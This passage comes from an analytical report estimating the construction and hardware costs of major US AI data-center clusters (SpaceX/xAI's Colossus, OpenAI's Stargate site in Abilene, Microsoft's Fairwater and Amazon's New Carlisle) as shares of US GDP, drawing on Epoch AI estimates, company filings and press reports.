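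Since then the company has reported 1.4 GW of computing capacity at the end of June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and 1.7 GW at the end of September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. Heffernan explains that SpaceX calls this measure "nameplate compute draw" and calculates it by multiplying the number of installed chips by their power draw, so a chip can count before it has any electricity. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites total about 1.29 GW in June and 1.59 GW in late November. Skidmore (2026) notes in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that it is still unclear how much of the capacity Musk claims in the Memphis area is operational and how much is installed without power.

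### Checking the cost against SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX reports capital spending for its AI business as a whole, not for each site. The S-1/A gives $0.5 billion for 2023, $5.6 billion for 2024, $12.7 billion for 2025 and $7.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Spending rose to $15.8 billion in the second quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and to $16.4 billion in the third, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. The two Colossus sites were by far the AI business's largest construction projects for most of that time, so the total should be close to their combined cost.

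Epoch AI's figures are close, but 15–19% higher through June 2026. Cheap construction may explain part of the difference. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the S-1 put the cost of building the first two groups of chips at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX deleted the number before publication, and the S-1/A claims only that construction costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt for everything except hardware equals $13.7 million per megawatt of server power, five times the deleted number.

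The last column below shows the total recalculated using the deleted figure for all construction at Colossus 2, including the later expansion, with everything else unchanged.

| End of | AI capital spending since 2023 | Both sites, Epoch AI | Both sites, with cheaper construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $18.8 billion | $22.0 billion | $19.7 billion |
| March 2026 | $26.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $26.8 billion |
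| June 2026 | $42.3 billion | $48.7 billion | $39.7 billion |

(The March row uses a stage that Epoch AI dates to 6 April.) The cheaper version fits better, especially in March. By the end of September, total spending had reached $58.7 billion. If the site already had the chips Musk listed that month, the two clusters would have cost $60.1 billion at Epoch AI's price and $48.2 billion with cheaper construction, so the reported spending again falls between the two estimates.

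None of this proves that construction cost $2.7 million per megawatt. The total may be too high, because the AI business also includes the social network X and its spending may cover batteries, power equipment and chips for unfinished buildings. But SpaceX leases some of its buildings or processors, and leased equipment may not appear in capital spending. It is also unclear what the $2.7 million includes. That figure is best treated as a lower limit, which would put Colossus 2 at $35 billion, or 0.11% of GDP, instead of $47 billion, or 0.14%.

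The hardware price looks more solid. xAI reportedly bought 300,000 Nvidia chips for at least $18 billion, or $60,000 per chip. At Epoch AI's price of $26 per watt, a GB300 that needs 2.28 kW, including its share of network equipment, would cost about $59,300. The match may be partly luck, since the purchase price may have been higher than $18 billion and may not have covered the network. Still, hardware makes up about two-thirds of Epoch AI's total, so a large error in the hardware price would have shown up in SpaceX's accounts as well.

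The gap between SpaceX's spending and the cost of the two existing sites is likely to widen. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, expects the whole company to invest $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter, according to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion*. But CNA reported that spending would stay near the third quarter's $19.6 billion. If Johnsen's figure is right, SpaceX will spend about 0.11–0.12% of a year's US GDP in three months, though some of that will go to rockets and satellites.

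### Reused buildings and on-site power

xAI built quickly partly because it did not start with an empty field. The S-1/A says that the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 came online in 122 days, inside the shell of the old factory. At Colossus 2 the first 110,000 took 91 days and the next 110,000 took 64. The filing compares this with about two years for a new 100 MW data center.

The 91 days cannot include all the work on the site. Epoch AI's images show land clearing in late February 2025, and the gas turbines were still not fully connected on 8 September. Everything looked complete by 19 October. The first cluster therefore took between six and eight months from the first work on the site, still much faster than the benchmark.

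Electricity was the other obstacle, and xAI at first generated almost all the power for both sites itself rather than wait for a large grid connection. For Colossus 2, it put gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where Epoch AI thinks xAI may have expected faster approval. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports 89 turbines with a capacity of about 2.5 GW, along with 1,377 Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of a shipping container. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) puts the batteries already being installed at 5.9 GWh, enough to run 1,246 MW of computing hardware for nearly five hours.

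Most of the turbines are temporary. Mississippi has issued a permit for 41 of them, with a combined 1.2 GW, and Skidmore reports that SpaceX has agreed to remove 69 others. Tom's Hardware gives July 2027 as the deadline. The grid is starting to take over some of the load. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional utility, had connected the site by 1 December. Musk said the connection would provide almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm this.

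The power plant adds little to the cost as a share of GDP. At Goldman Sachs's price for new generating capacity, a permanent 1.2 GW plant would add about $3 billion, which is 6% of Epoch AI's cost figure for Colossus 2 and 0.009% of GDP. SpaceX may not pay all of that. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, described a plan for a joint venture to own about 900 MW of turbines. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a turbine owner, would hold 50.1% of the venture and xAI the rest.

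The turbines saved time, which was worth more than the plant cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity. At that rate, bringing forward a contract of the same size by about two and a half months would cover the plant's $3 billion cost, excluding fuel and other running costs.

The method also had drawbacks for other people. Civil rights and environmental groups, including the NAACP, accused the company of running 27 turbines without permits, and a federal lawsuit over air pollution is ongoing. In October, according to ServerNews, Mississippi's environmental regulator sought fines of about $6.1 million because construction at three sites had begun before a required stormwater permit was in effect. Anthropic pays that much in under four hours, and fines of that size are too small to affect the cost of the cluster or the decision to build first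 and finish the paperwork later.

### The $20 billion for Southaven

Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes a planned $20 billion, 2 GW campus in Mississippi connected with the name MACROHARDRR. It would be easy to add this $20 billion to the cost of Colossus 2, but that would count many of the same chips twice. The S-1/A defines "COLOSSUS II" as the company's data centers in both Memphis and Southaven, and ServerNews lists the following buildings as parts of it:

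| Building | Planned chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | 330,000 | Probably in operation by September 2026 |
| Macrohardrr | 220,000 | Probably in operation by September 2026 |
| Minihard | 220,000 | Confirmed in July 2026 |
| Gun Range and Spam | About 420,000 together | Musk expected them in November and December 2026 |

Macrohard and Macrohardrr together have 550,000 chips, the same number Musk gave in September, and those chips need almost exactly the 1,246 MW that Epoch AI now gives for Colossus 2. The $47 billion therefore very probably includes Macrohardrr already.

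The $20 billion also makes more sense for one building than for a 2 GW campus. Spread over 2 GW, it is $10 billion per gigawatt, about a quarter of Epoch AI's price and barely enough for the buildings and electrical equipment at normal rates. But 220,000 GB300 chips need about 500 MW of IT power, and a complete site of that size costs $19 billion at Epoch AI's price. Most likely, the $20 billion pays for Macrohardrr and its chips, while the 2 GW describes the larger complex. The building itself is a small part of such a budget; a permit application for another building next door listed a cost of $659 million.

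If Musk finished everything on the list, Colossus 2 would have about 1.2 million chips, need about 2.7 GW of IT power and cost $103 billion, or **0.31% of GDP**. He expects to finish by the end of 2026. Other estimates are lower. Skidmore gives 1.7 GW after two more buildings open, which would cost $64 billion, or 0.19% of GDP, if that figure refers to IT power. Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW in February 2027, but it expects the permanent cooling equipment to support only about 1,390 MW, with mobile coolers needed for the rest.

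Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis are more optimistic about construction, which they expect to take about five months for Minihard and four for Gun Range. A finished hall still needs chips and electricity, and Tom's Hardware notes that the photographs do not show whether the racks are inside. After what happened in January, the $103 billion is better read as a planned cost than as the cost of an existing cluster.

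### Who uses the clusters

xAI originally built Colossus to train Grok, its own family of AI models. Now SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue by renting the computers to others. CNA reports AI revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from computing capacity.

Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, which gives it more than 300 MW and 220,000 chips. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2:

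- Anthropic, from June 2026
- Cursor, a coding tool whose maker SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion
- SpaceXAI (the former xAI), which trains Grok there

According to Heffernan, Reflection AI, an AI developer, has rented GB300 chips at Colossus 2 since July for $150 million a month. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips starting in October. With so many customers, a single training run is unlikely to use the whole cluster, so its cost could be well below even the run share of a cluster this size.

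The rent Anthropic pays helps explain why SpaceX keeps building. The Decoder puts it at $15 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a month. If the payments cover only Colossus 1, as Heffernan writes, they exceed that site's estimated cost in less than 11 months, not counting electricity and other expenses.

Morningstar goes much further and says that SpaceX could recover its investment in AI infrastructure in under a month. That appears to count only construction. At $2.7 million per megawatt, the first 430 MW at Colossus 2 cost about $1.2 billion to build, which is less than a month of Anthropic's rent. The chips and network equipment cost another $12.7 billion at Epoch AI's price, or ten more months of rent. Recovering that money also depends on the customers staying, and Heffernan reports that either side can end the Google contract with 90 days' notice after an initial phase.

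## OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene

The AI cluster in Abilene, Texas, cost about $31 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, or **0.094% of US GDP**. It is the first site of Stargate, a programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank whose total cost of $500 billion is about 16 times that of the Abilene site.

### The programme and the site

The programme's $500 billion equals 1.5% of US GDP, but it covers four years and many sites, so it doesn't show that a single cluster has passed 1%. Spending averages $125 billion a year, or 0.38% of GDP. The original plan was for 20 data centers, according to *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*, which works out to an average of $25 billion each, or 0.08% of GDP.

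Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven US sites as of April 2026, with the planned facility power of each. The table gives Epoch AI's own cost estimate for Abilene. The cost for each of the other sites is its planned power multiplied by $27 billion per gigawatt, Epoch AI's price at an overhead ratio of 1.4.

| Site | Planned facility power | Cost | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | $31 billion | 0.09% |
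| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | $54 billion | 0.16% |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | $59 billion | 0.18% |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | $32 billion | 0.10% |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | $35 billion | 0.11% |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | $38 billion | 0.11% |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Up to $8 billion | Up to 0.02% |

The seven sites would together cost about $260 billion, roughly half the announced $500 billion budget. Using Vera Rubin chips at the six unfinished sites would raise the total to about $320 billion. At Nvidia's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, the seven sites would cost $480 billion, so the budget may be based on a similar price. The list of sites predates the 10 GW Ohio campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

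### Eight buildings

Abilene has eight buildings of the same design, each with 103 MW of IT power. To estimate facility power, Epoch AI compared six sources, including reports of the site's power capacity and its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, or 1.43 times the IT power. At that figure, the eight buildings need 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that the developer, Crusoe, announced.

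The dates and costs below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | Cost | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion | 0.012% |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion | 0.024% |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion | 0.047% |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion | 0.071% |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion | 0.094% |

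Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024. Over the 29 months to November 2026, spending averaged $12.9 billion a year, which is an annual build share of 0.039%.

The highest of the six power estimates, which implies a cost of about $40 billion, or 0.12% of GDP, is unlikely to be right given Oracle's own figures. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said on a 10 September earnings call that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts (MW) and 75% of total capacity, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That is 103 MW per building and 824 MW for the campus.

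Chip deliveries provide another check. Crusoe (2025) designed each building for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so six full buildings would hold 300,000. Oracle had received more than 96,000 at Abilene by its December 2025 report, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*. Magouyrk said that Oracle delivered another 131,000 between June and August 2026, 1.9 times the previous quarter's total, which was therefore about 69,000. The three figures add up to 296,000, excluding the winter quarter, from December to February, when Building 2 started up. Deliveries that quarter were probably small, because the first 96,000 chips were already nearly enough for two buildings.

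The same figures suggest Epoch AI's May date is slightly early. By the end of that month, Oracle had delivered roughly 165,000 chips, enough for three buildings and part of a fourth.

The November row is the least certain. Epoch AI inferred it from a satellite image of 24 March, in which Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had in September. It assumed that Building 3 had started seven months after its September image, in April. But Epoch AI's timeline now puts that start in late May, eight months after the image, and the same reasoning would put Building 8's start in the second half of November. On 20 November, Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete", according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. The part that Oracle has confirmed as delivered cost $23.4 billion, or 0.071% of GDP. The finished campus costs $31.2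 billion, or 0.094%, and Epoch AI projects no growth beyond that.

Epoch AI's early estimate of the campus's cost was $32 billion. Multiplying the same 824 MW of IT power by Epoch's older price per gigawatt of server power gives about that figure.

### Who pays for what

The site's buildings belong to a joint venture of Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the whole campus and fills it with its own chips, and OpenAI rents the computing capacity from Oracle. The land is part of the Lancium Clean Campus, a 1,100-acre site originally meant for bitcoin mining, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*.

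The joint venture started in October 2024 with $3.4 billion for two buildings and grew in May 2025 to $15 billion for all eight. Most of the money is borrowed. JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion loan for the first two buildings and led a group of lenders that provided $7.1 billion for the other six, for a total of $9.4 billion. Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*, a Reuters story based on Financial Times reporting, puts the debt at $9.6 billion, plus around $5 billion invested by Crusoe and Blue Owl. It also reports that Oracle's lease runs for 15 years.

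| Party | What it provides | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan and other lenders | Loans for the buildings | $9.4–9.6 billion | 0.03% |
| Crusoe, Blue Owl and partners | The rest of the money for the buildings | About $5 billion | 0.015% |
| Oracle | Chips, servers and network | About $21 billion (Epoch AI's price) | 0.065% |
| OpenAI | Payments for computing capacity | No share of the capital cost | – |

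No company's balance sheet shows the whole cost of the cluster. Converge Digest reports that Oracle spends no cash on large facilities until they are ready for use, and only then buys the equipment, so its capital spending at Abilene is mostly for hardware. Adding up all the companies' balance sheets could count the same buildings twice, once for the joint venture and once for Oracle, because accounting rules require Oracle to record a long lease as its own asset.

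Even the hardware is hard to trace through Oracle's accounts. The company reported $28.45 billion of capital spending across all its sites for the June–August quarter, but Constellation Research puts the net outlay at $17.97 billion because customers had prepaid $10.5 billion. Magouyrk also mentioned contracts in which customers bring their own hardware, which might never appear in Oracle's capital spending. Oracle raised another $20 billion in November, about half in stock and half in debt, to pay for its remaining commitments to OpenAI, which include 4.5 GW beyond Abilene.

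OpenAI pays for the campus over time. Rent covering all the campus's costs would be about $7 billion a year, or 0.02% of GDP, based on Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power.

Abilene is part of the Stargate programme because OpenAI uses the site, but The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega facility* reports that Stargate itself has no financial involvement in it. Abilene's cost may therefore not come out of any common $500 billion fund.

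### Checking the $31 billion

The joint venture's budget suggests that Epoch AI's estimate is too low. At $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the buildings, land and utility works at Abilene would cost about $10 billion, but the owners raised $15 billion. That is $18.2 million per megawatt of IT power, close to Cushman & Wakefield's North American average of $17.6 million. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants. If he meant IT power, a campus the size of Abilene would cost $15.8 billion, which is close to the joint venture's budget.

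Part of the $15 billion is for items that Epoch AI leaves out. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) includes 300 MW of on-site power generation in the project. At Goldman Sachs's price for new capacity, that generation would cost about $0.75 billion. The budget may also include interest during construction and a contingency reserve, but these items are unlikely to add up to $5 billion.

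The reported chip order is harder to interpret, partly because it is unclear what counts as a chip. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would buy about 400,000 GB200 chips for $40 billion, nearly twice what all the hardware at Abilene would cost at Epoch AI's price. A GB200 combines two GPUs with an ordinary processor, as SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) explains, so 400,000 of them would contain 800,000 GPUs. However, Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually mean single GPUs when they give numbers like these.

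The $40 billion price fits an order of 800,000 GPUs at $50,000 each, close to the $47,000 implied by Bernstein's estimate of $3.4 million for the computing hardware in a 72-GPU rack. But the buildings are sized for 400,000 GPUs, and twice as many would need about 1.6 GW of IT power, which the campus does not have. If the order was for 400,000, Oracle would be paying $100,000 per GPU, far more than the $60,000 that xAI reportedly paid. Part of the order may have been for other sites, or the reported number of GPUs and the price may have referred to different things. It is therefore safest to treat the $40 billion as an upper limit.

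| Basis | Buildings and power | Hardware | Total | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's price for both | $10 billion | $21 billion | $31 billion | 0.09% |
| Joint venture's budget, Epoch AI's hardware price | $15 billion | $21 billion | $36 billion | 0.11% |
| Joint venture's budget, reported chip order | $15 billion | $40 billion | $55 billion | 0.17% |

The middle row is probably closest to what the companies spent, because it uses a disclosed construction budget and a hardware price consistent with other purchases. Epoch AI's $31 billion is better for comparisons with other sites, because Epoch AI calculates every site's cost the same way.

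### Gas turbines and delays

Crusoe built its own power plant at Abilene to avoid waiting for a full grid connection. In 2024 it applied for a permit for a 360 MW gas plant, and Texas approved the application six days later, according to Cleanview. That December it ordered ten turbines derived from jet engines, because the larger turbines that utilities use had waits of up to seven years. The plant looked complete in a satellite image from March 2026. It can supply about 30% of the campus's full load, and the grid has to supply the rest through a 200 MW substation and a newer 1 GW one.

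Cleanview contrasts Lochmiller's $19.2 billion per gigawatt with $9–11 billion for a typical "powered shell", a data center without its chips. It attributes the extra cost to the power plants, but they can account for only part of it. At $2,500 per kilowatt, the 360 MW plant would cost $0.9 billion, or 0.003% of GDP. Even a plant large enough for a full gigawatt of IT power at Abilene's overhead ratio would cost about $3.6 billion, less than half the gap. Builders also worked around the clock, with more than 6,400 construction workers on site every day in September 2025, according to Oracle (2025). An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" approach "has definitely not been cheap".

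A year after it began putting up the walls of the first two buildings, Crusoe announced that they were live, although Epoch AI thinks the second was not fully running until December. The Information reported that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during the first winter. In 2025 Crusoe expected to energize the entire campus by mid-2026, but the schedule slipped. Building permits gave March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings, and Cleanview found that they were still not online in June.

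Outside observers also had trouble telling which finished buildings were operating. In its April report, Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was running at Abilene, the capacity of two buildings, and Epoch AI moved the start of the other two to late May. With that correction, the cluster operating at that time cost 0.024% of GDP rather than 0.047%.

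Magouyrk said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, and OpenAI had already released the model when he spoke on 10 September. Because of the delays, buildings 5 and 6 had only just become available, so the training run probably used at most four buildings, which together cost about $15.6 billion.

### The expansion that went to Microsoft

OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW. In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped the plan after negotiations over financing and changes in OpenAI's needs, according to PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Later that month, Crusoe announced it would instead build a 900 MW campus next door for Microsoft.

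Epoch AI lists the new campus separately. It projects two buildings with a combined 672 MW of IT power and a cost of $25.5 billion, or 0.077% of GDP, and expects them to open in September and November 2027. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, they should provide about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly 50% more than the eight older buildings, while using less power. The more realistic price for a Vera Rubin site is $48 billion per gigawatt, which would bring the cost to $32 billion, or 0.10% of GDP.

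If OpenAI had kept the expansion, Abilene would have become a single cluster with about 1.5 GW of IT power, costing $57–63 billion, or 0.17–0.19% of GDP. OpenAI decided to put the capacity at other locations. Oracle's next large campus for OpenAI is in neighbouring Shackelford County, where the developer plans 1.4 GW of IT power. Oracle said in its November statement that it expected to hand over the first Vera Rubin racks there within weeks. At the same $48 billion per gigawatt, the completed campus would cost $67 billion, or 0.20% of GDP.

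## Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin and Amazon's New Carlisle

The two largest AI sites now planned in the United States are Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI expects both to reach full size in 2028. Fairwater would then cost about $86 billion, or **0.26% of US GDP**, and New Carlisle about $73 billion, or **0.22%**. Both companies have announced far smaller sums. Microsoft's announcements for Wisconsin add up to $7.3 billion, about a twelfth of Fairwater's estimated cost.

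The power and cost figures below come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. For the annual build shares, the build starts with the first land clearing, which was in July 2023 at Fairwater and February 2024 at New Carlisle.

| Site and stage | IT power | Cost | Cost share | Annual build share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, now | 369 MW | $14.0 billion | 0.042% | 0.015% |
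| Fairwater, May 2028 (projected) | 2,263 MW | $85.7 billion | 0.26% | 0.054% |
| New Carlisle, now | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion | 0.12% | 0.044% |
| New Carlisle, March 2028 (projected) | 1,925 MW | $72.9 billion | 0.22% | 0.054% |

### What Microsoft announced for Wisconsin

When Microsoft broke ground in Mount Pleasant in 2023, it estimated the project's cost at $1 billion, according to DatacenterDynamics. In May 2024 it raised the figure to $3.3 billion, to be spent by the end of 2026. In September 2025 it promised another $4 billion over three years for a second data center "of similar size and scale", according to Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*. The $7.3 billion total equals 0.022% of US GDP.

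Epoch AI estimates that the first data center alone cost $14.0 billion, more than four times the $3.3 billion. The power figure behind this estimate looks sound. Goldstein describes the first campus as a 450 MW project. If that is facility power, dividing by Epoch AI's usual overhead ratio of 1.2 for large cloud companies gives 375 MW of IT power, almost the same as Epoch AI's 369 MW.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that Microsoft's sums leave out the chips, though the announcements don't make this clear. According to Electrical Wholesaling's *Microsoft to Invest $3.3 Billion in Cloud Computing/AI in Southeastern Wisconsin* (2024), the money was for developing a data center campus to expand Microsoft's national cloud and AI capacity, and that could include buying servers. In State of Wisconsin's *Gov. Evers, Microsoft Officials Announce New $4 Billion Investment in Mount Pleasant*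 (2025), the governor's office repeated the sums and deadlines without listing what the money would buy. Some journalists treated the $3.3 billion as the full cost of the site. For example, heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* gives it as the cost of a site with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

The $3.3 billion price is too low to include the chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 446,000 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 176,000 Blackwell chips. Even if Microsoft had spent the entire amount on them, it would have paid less than $19,000 per chip, compared with the $60,000 xAI reportedly paid.

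Microsoft's estimate of its local spending also suggests that the $7.3 billion excludes most of the computing hardware. Microsoft (2026) estimates that it will spend $4.7 billion locally on data center construction in Wisconsin between 2024 and 2028, the same years that the $7.3 billion covers. Mandala's *Demonstrating the local benefits of AI infrastructure in Wisconsin* (2026), a study Microsoft commissioned, puts such spending at $1.1 billion for suppliers in Outagamie County, mainly building contractors and steel fabricators, and $700 million for construction suppliers in Racine County. If the $4.7 billion is part of the $7.3 billion, only $2.6 billion remains for everything Microsoft buys outside the state, while the hardware for two data centers of this size costs about $19 billion at Epoch AI's price.

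The announced sums are plausible if they exclude chips. They work out to $9.9 million per megawatt of IT power, close to Goldman Sachs's figure of $10 million for older cloud facilities and a little below Epoch AI's figure of $12 million for everything except hardware.

### Why property values are no better

WPR's *Local leaders see data centers as revenue boon* reports that Microsoft promised to create $1.4 billion in property value in the village of Mount Pleasant by the start of 2028. The company had passed that mark by May 2026, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Microsoft Says 375 Workers Hired for Mount Pleasant Data Center* (2026). WPR's *Microsoft Wants to Build 15 More Data Centers in Mount Pleasant* (2026) puts the taxable value of the planned expansion at $7.97 billion for a campus of nine data centers and $5.3 billion for another six.

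These are planners' estimates of what the village could tax, and they can change even if what Microsoft builds does not. In October 2026 the village cut its estimate for the nine-building campus from about $10 million to $7.7 million per acre, although the planned floor space had grown. A village spokesman quoted in Casey (2026), *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*, attributed the cut to a more conservative method. The change lowers the estimated value of the 791-acre campus from $7.97 billion to about $6.1 billion. Epoch AI's figures imply a cost of $57.8 billion for the same nine buildings with their chips.

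### From four large buildings to eleven

Epoch AI has lowered its forecast for Fairwater. In November 2025 it expected the campus to cost over $100 billion, more than 0.30% of GDP, and to be fully operational by September 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) put the campus's power at 3.3 GW, with four buildings of around a gigawatt each, and warned that the estimate was more speculative than its others.

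Microsoft then changed the design to nine new buildings, which would bring the total to eleven with the two data centers of the first phase. The village's planning commission was considering the plan in January 2026, and by May satellite images showed that crews had regraded the land for it. Epoch AI now projects a capacity of 2,263 MW and a cost of $85.7 billion.

The campus's planned IT power fell by about 18%, from 2.75 GW to 2,263 MW. The old forecast of 3.3 GW was for facility power, which at an overhead ratio of 1.2 corresponds to 3.3 / 1.2 = 2.75 GW of IT power. Comparing 3.3 GW directly with 2,263 MW would overstate the reduction as about a third. At Epoch AI's current price, 2.75 GW would cost $104 billion. The smaller design therefore explains the lower cost, which reduced the cost share by at least 0.04 percentage points.

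In October 2026 the planning commission approved another change to the plan, which now has seven buildings instead of nine. Casey reports that total floor space still rises from 5.2 million to 5.8 million square feet, and that Microsoft denied any "reduction in our ambition". If power grows in proportion to floor space, the finished campus would have about 2,440 MW of IT power and cost $92 billion, or 0.28% of GDP. These estimates are rough because the floor space includes offices and the village expects it to change again.

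Chip prices could have a larger effect. Nearly all of the campus is still to be built, and Epoch AI assumes in its projection that the later buildings will get about twice as much computing capacity per megawatt as the first. That implies a newer and probably more expensive generation of chips. At $48 billion per gigawatt, the cost of a Vera Rubin site, everything after the first data center would cost $91 billion. That would bring the whole campus to about $105 billion, or 0.32% of GDP, and cancel the saving from the smaller design.

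Neither total includes the six data centers that Microsoft has proposed for a separate campus nearby. If they used as much power per square foot as Epoch AI's figures imply for the nine-building plan, they would add roughly 1 GW of IT power. At Epoch AI's price, that would add roughly $39 billion, bringing the total to about $125 billion, or 0.38% of GDP. Microsoft has not confirmed when it would start construction on that campus.

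### Why 2028 is probably too early

Epoch AI expects the second data center to open in February 2027, based partly on a March 2025 statement from Microsoft. But in June 2026, Microsoft announced that it was still installing foundations and erecting steel there and would finish in 2028. The cluster could therefore stay at its current size, and at 0.042% of GDP, for a year or more longer than Epoch AI projects.

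The rest of the campus will take longer. On display boards for a June open house, Microsoft (2026) said it expects to finish the first four buildings of the expansion in late 2028, with more to follow in stages until 2030. It added that a data center may not be in operation when construction finishes. Work on the site has paused twice since 2023, according to Goldstein.

A delay leaves the cost share unchanged but spreads the spending over more years.

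| Forecast for the full campus | Completion | Cost | Cost share | Annual build share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | September 2027 | Over $100 billion | Over 0.30% | Over 0.07% |
| Epoch AI, July 2026 | May 2028 | $85.7 billion | 0.26% | 0.054% |
| Same cost, Microsoft's timetable | End of 2030 | $85.7 billion | 0.26% | 0.035% |
| Vera Rubin price, Microsoft's timetable | End of 2030 | $105 billion | 0.32% | 0.043% |

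If current-dollar GDP grows 5% a year, $85.7 billion would be only about 0.21% of GDP in late 2030.

### New Carlisle, stage by stage

Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic as part of their collaboration, Project Rainier. It opened the campus in many small steps, and the site reached a gigawatt of IT power while Fairwater still had one working data center. The dates and costs come from Epoch AI.

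| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | Cost | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | $15.1 billion | 0.046% |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | $23.7 billion | 0.072% |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | $34.5 billion | 0.104% |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion | 0.119% |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,925 MW | $72.9 billion | 0.221% |

Epoch AI cannot check these figures by counting fans, because Amazon cools the buildings with outside air and has no large cooling units around them. Epoch AI's cooling model therefore doesn't cover the site. The opening dates are based mostly on when each roof was finished. The October date, for instance, adds five months to the roof's completion date and four more for testing and unfinished equipment.

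The evidence is better for the early stages. In October 2025 the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, told an interviewer that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for the first seven buildings. The planned total is also close to press reports. Sherwood News gives up to 2.2 GW for the completed campus, or about 1,830 MW of IT power at an overhead ratio of 1.2. Epoch AI's figure, from an air quality permit filed in May 2026, is 1,925 MW, which is 5% higher.

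The March 2028 date is less certain. Epoch AI estimated it by adding the construction time of earlier buildings to May 2026, when it says several foundations were visible. But in its 3 June entry, it describes the same land as bare, with no foundations. If the June description is right, the last 14 buildings will probably open later than projected.

### Amazon's $11 billion

Amazon's announced investment is also far below the estimated cost. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) puts the campus at $11 billion, or 0.033% of GDP. Jain, in *AWS Project Rainier*, gives $11 billion for the first phase and $26 billion for both phases. The $26 billion figure has weaker support because it comes from a market-research profile.

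The two companies' announcements can be compared by dividing each sum by the IT power it most likely pays for. The table's New Carlisle figures are based on the assumption that the first phase means the 18 existing buildings and that both phases together mean all 32.

| Announced sum | IT power | Per megawatt | Epoch AI, without hardware | Epoch AI, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, first data center: $3.3 billion | 369 MW | $8.9 million | $4.4 billion | $14.0 billion |
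| Fairwater, second data center: $4 billion | 368 MW | $10.9 million | $4.4 billion | $13.9 billion |
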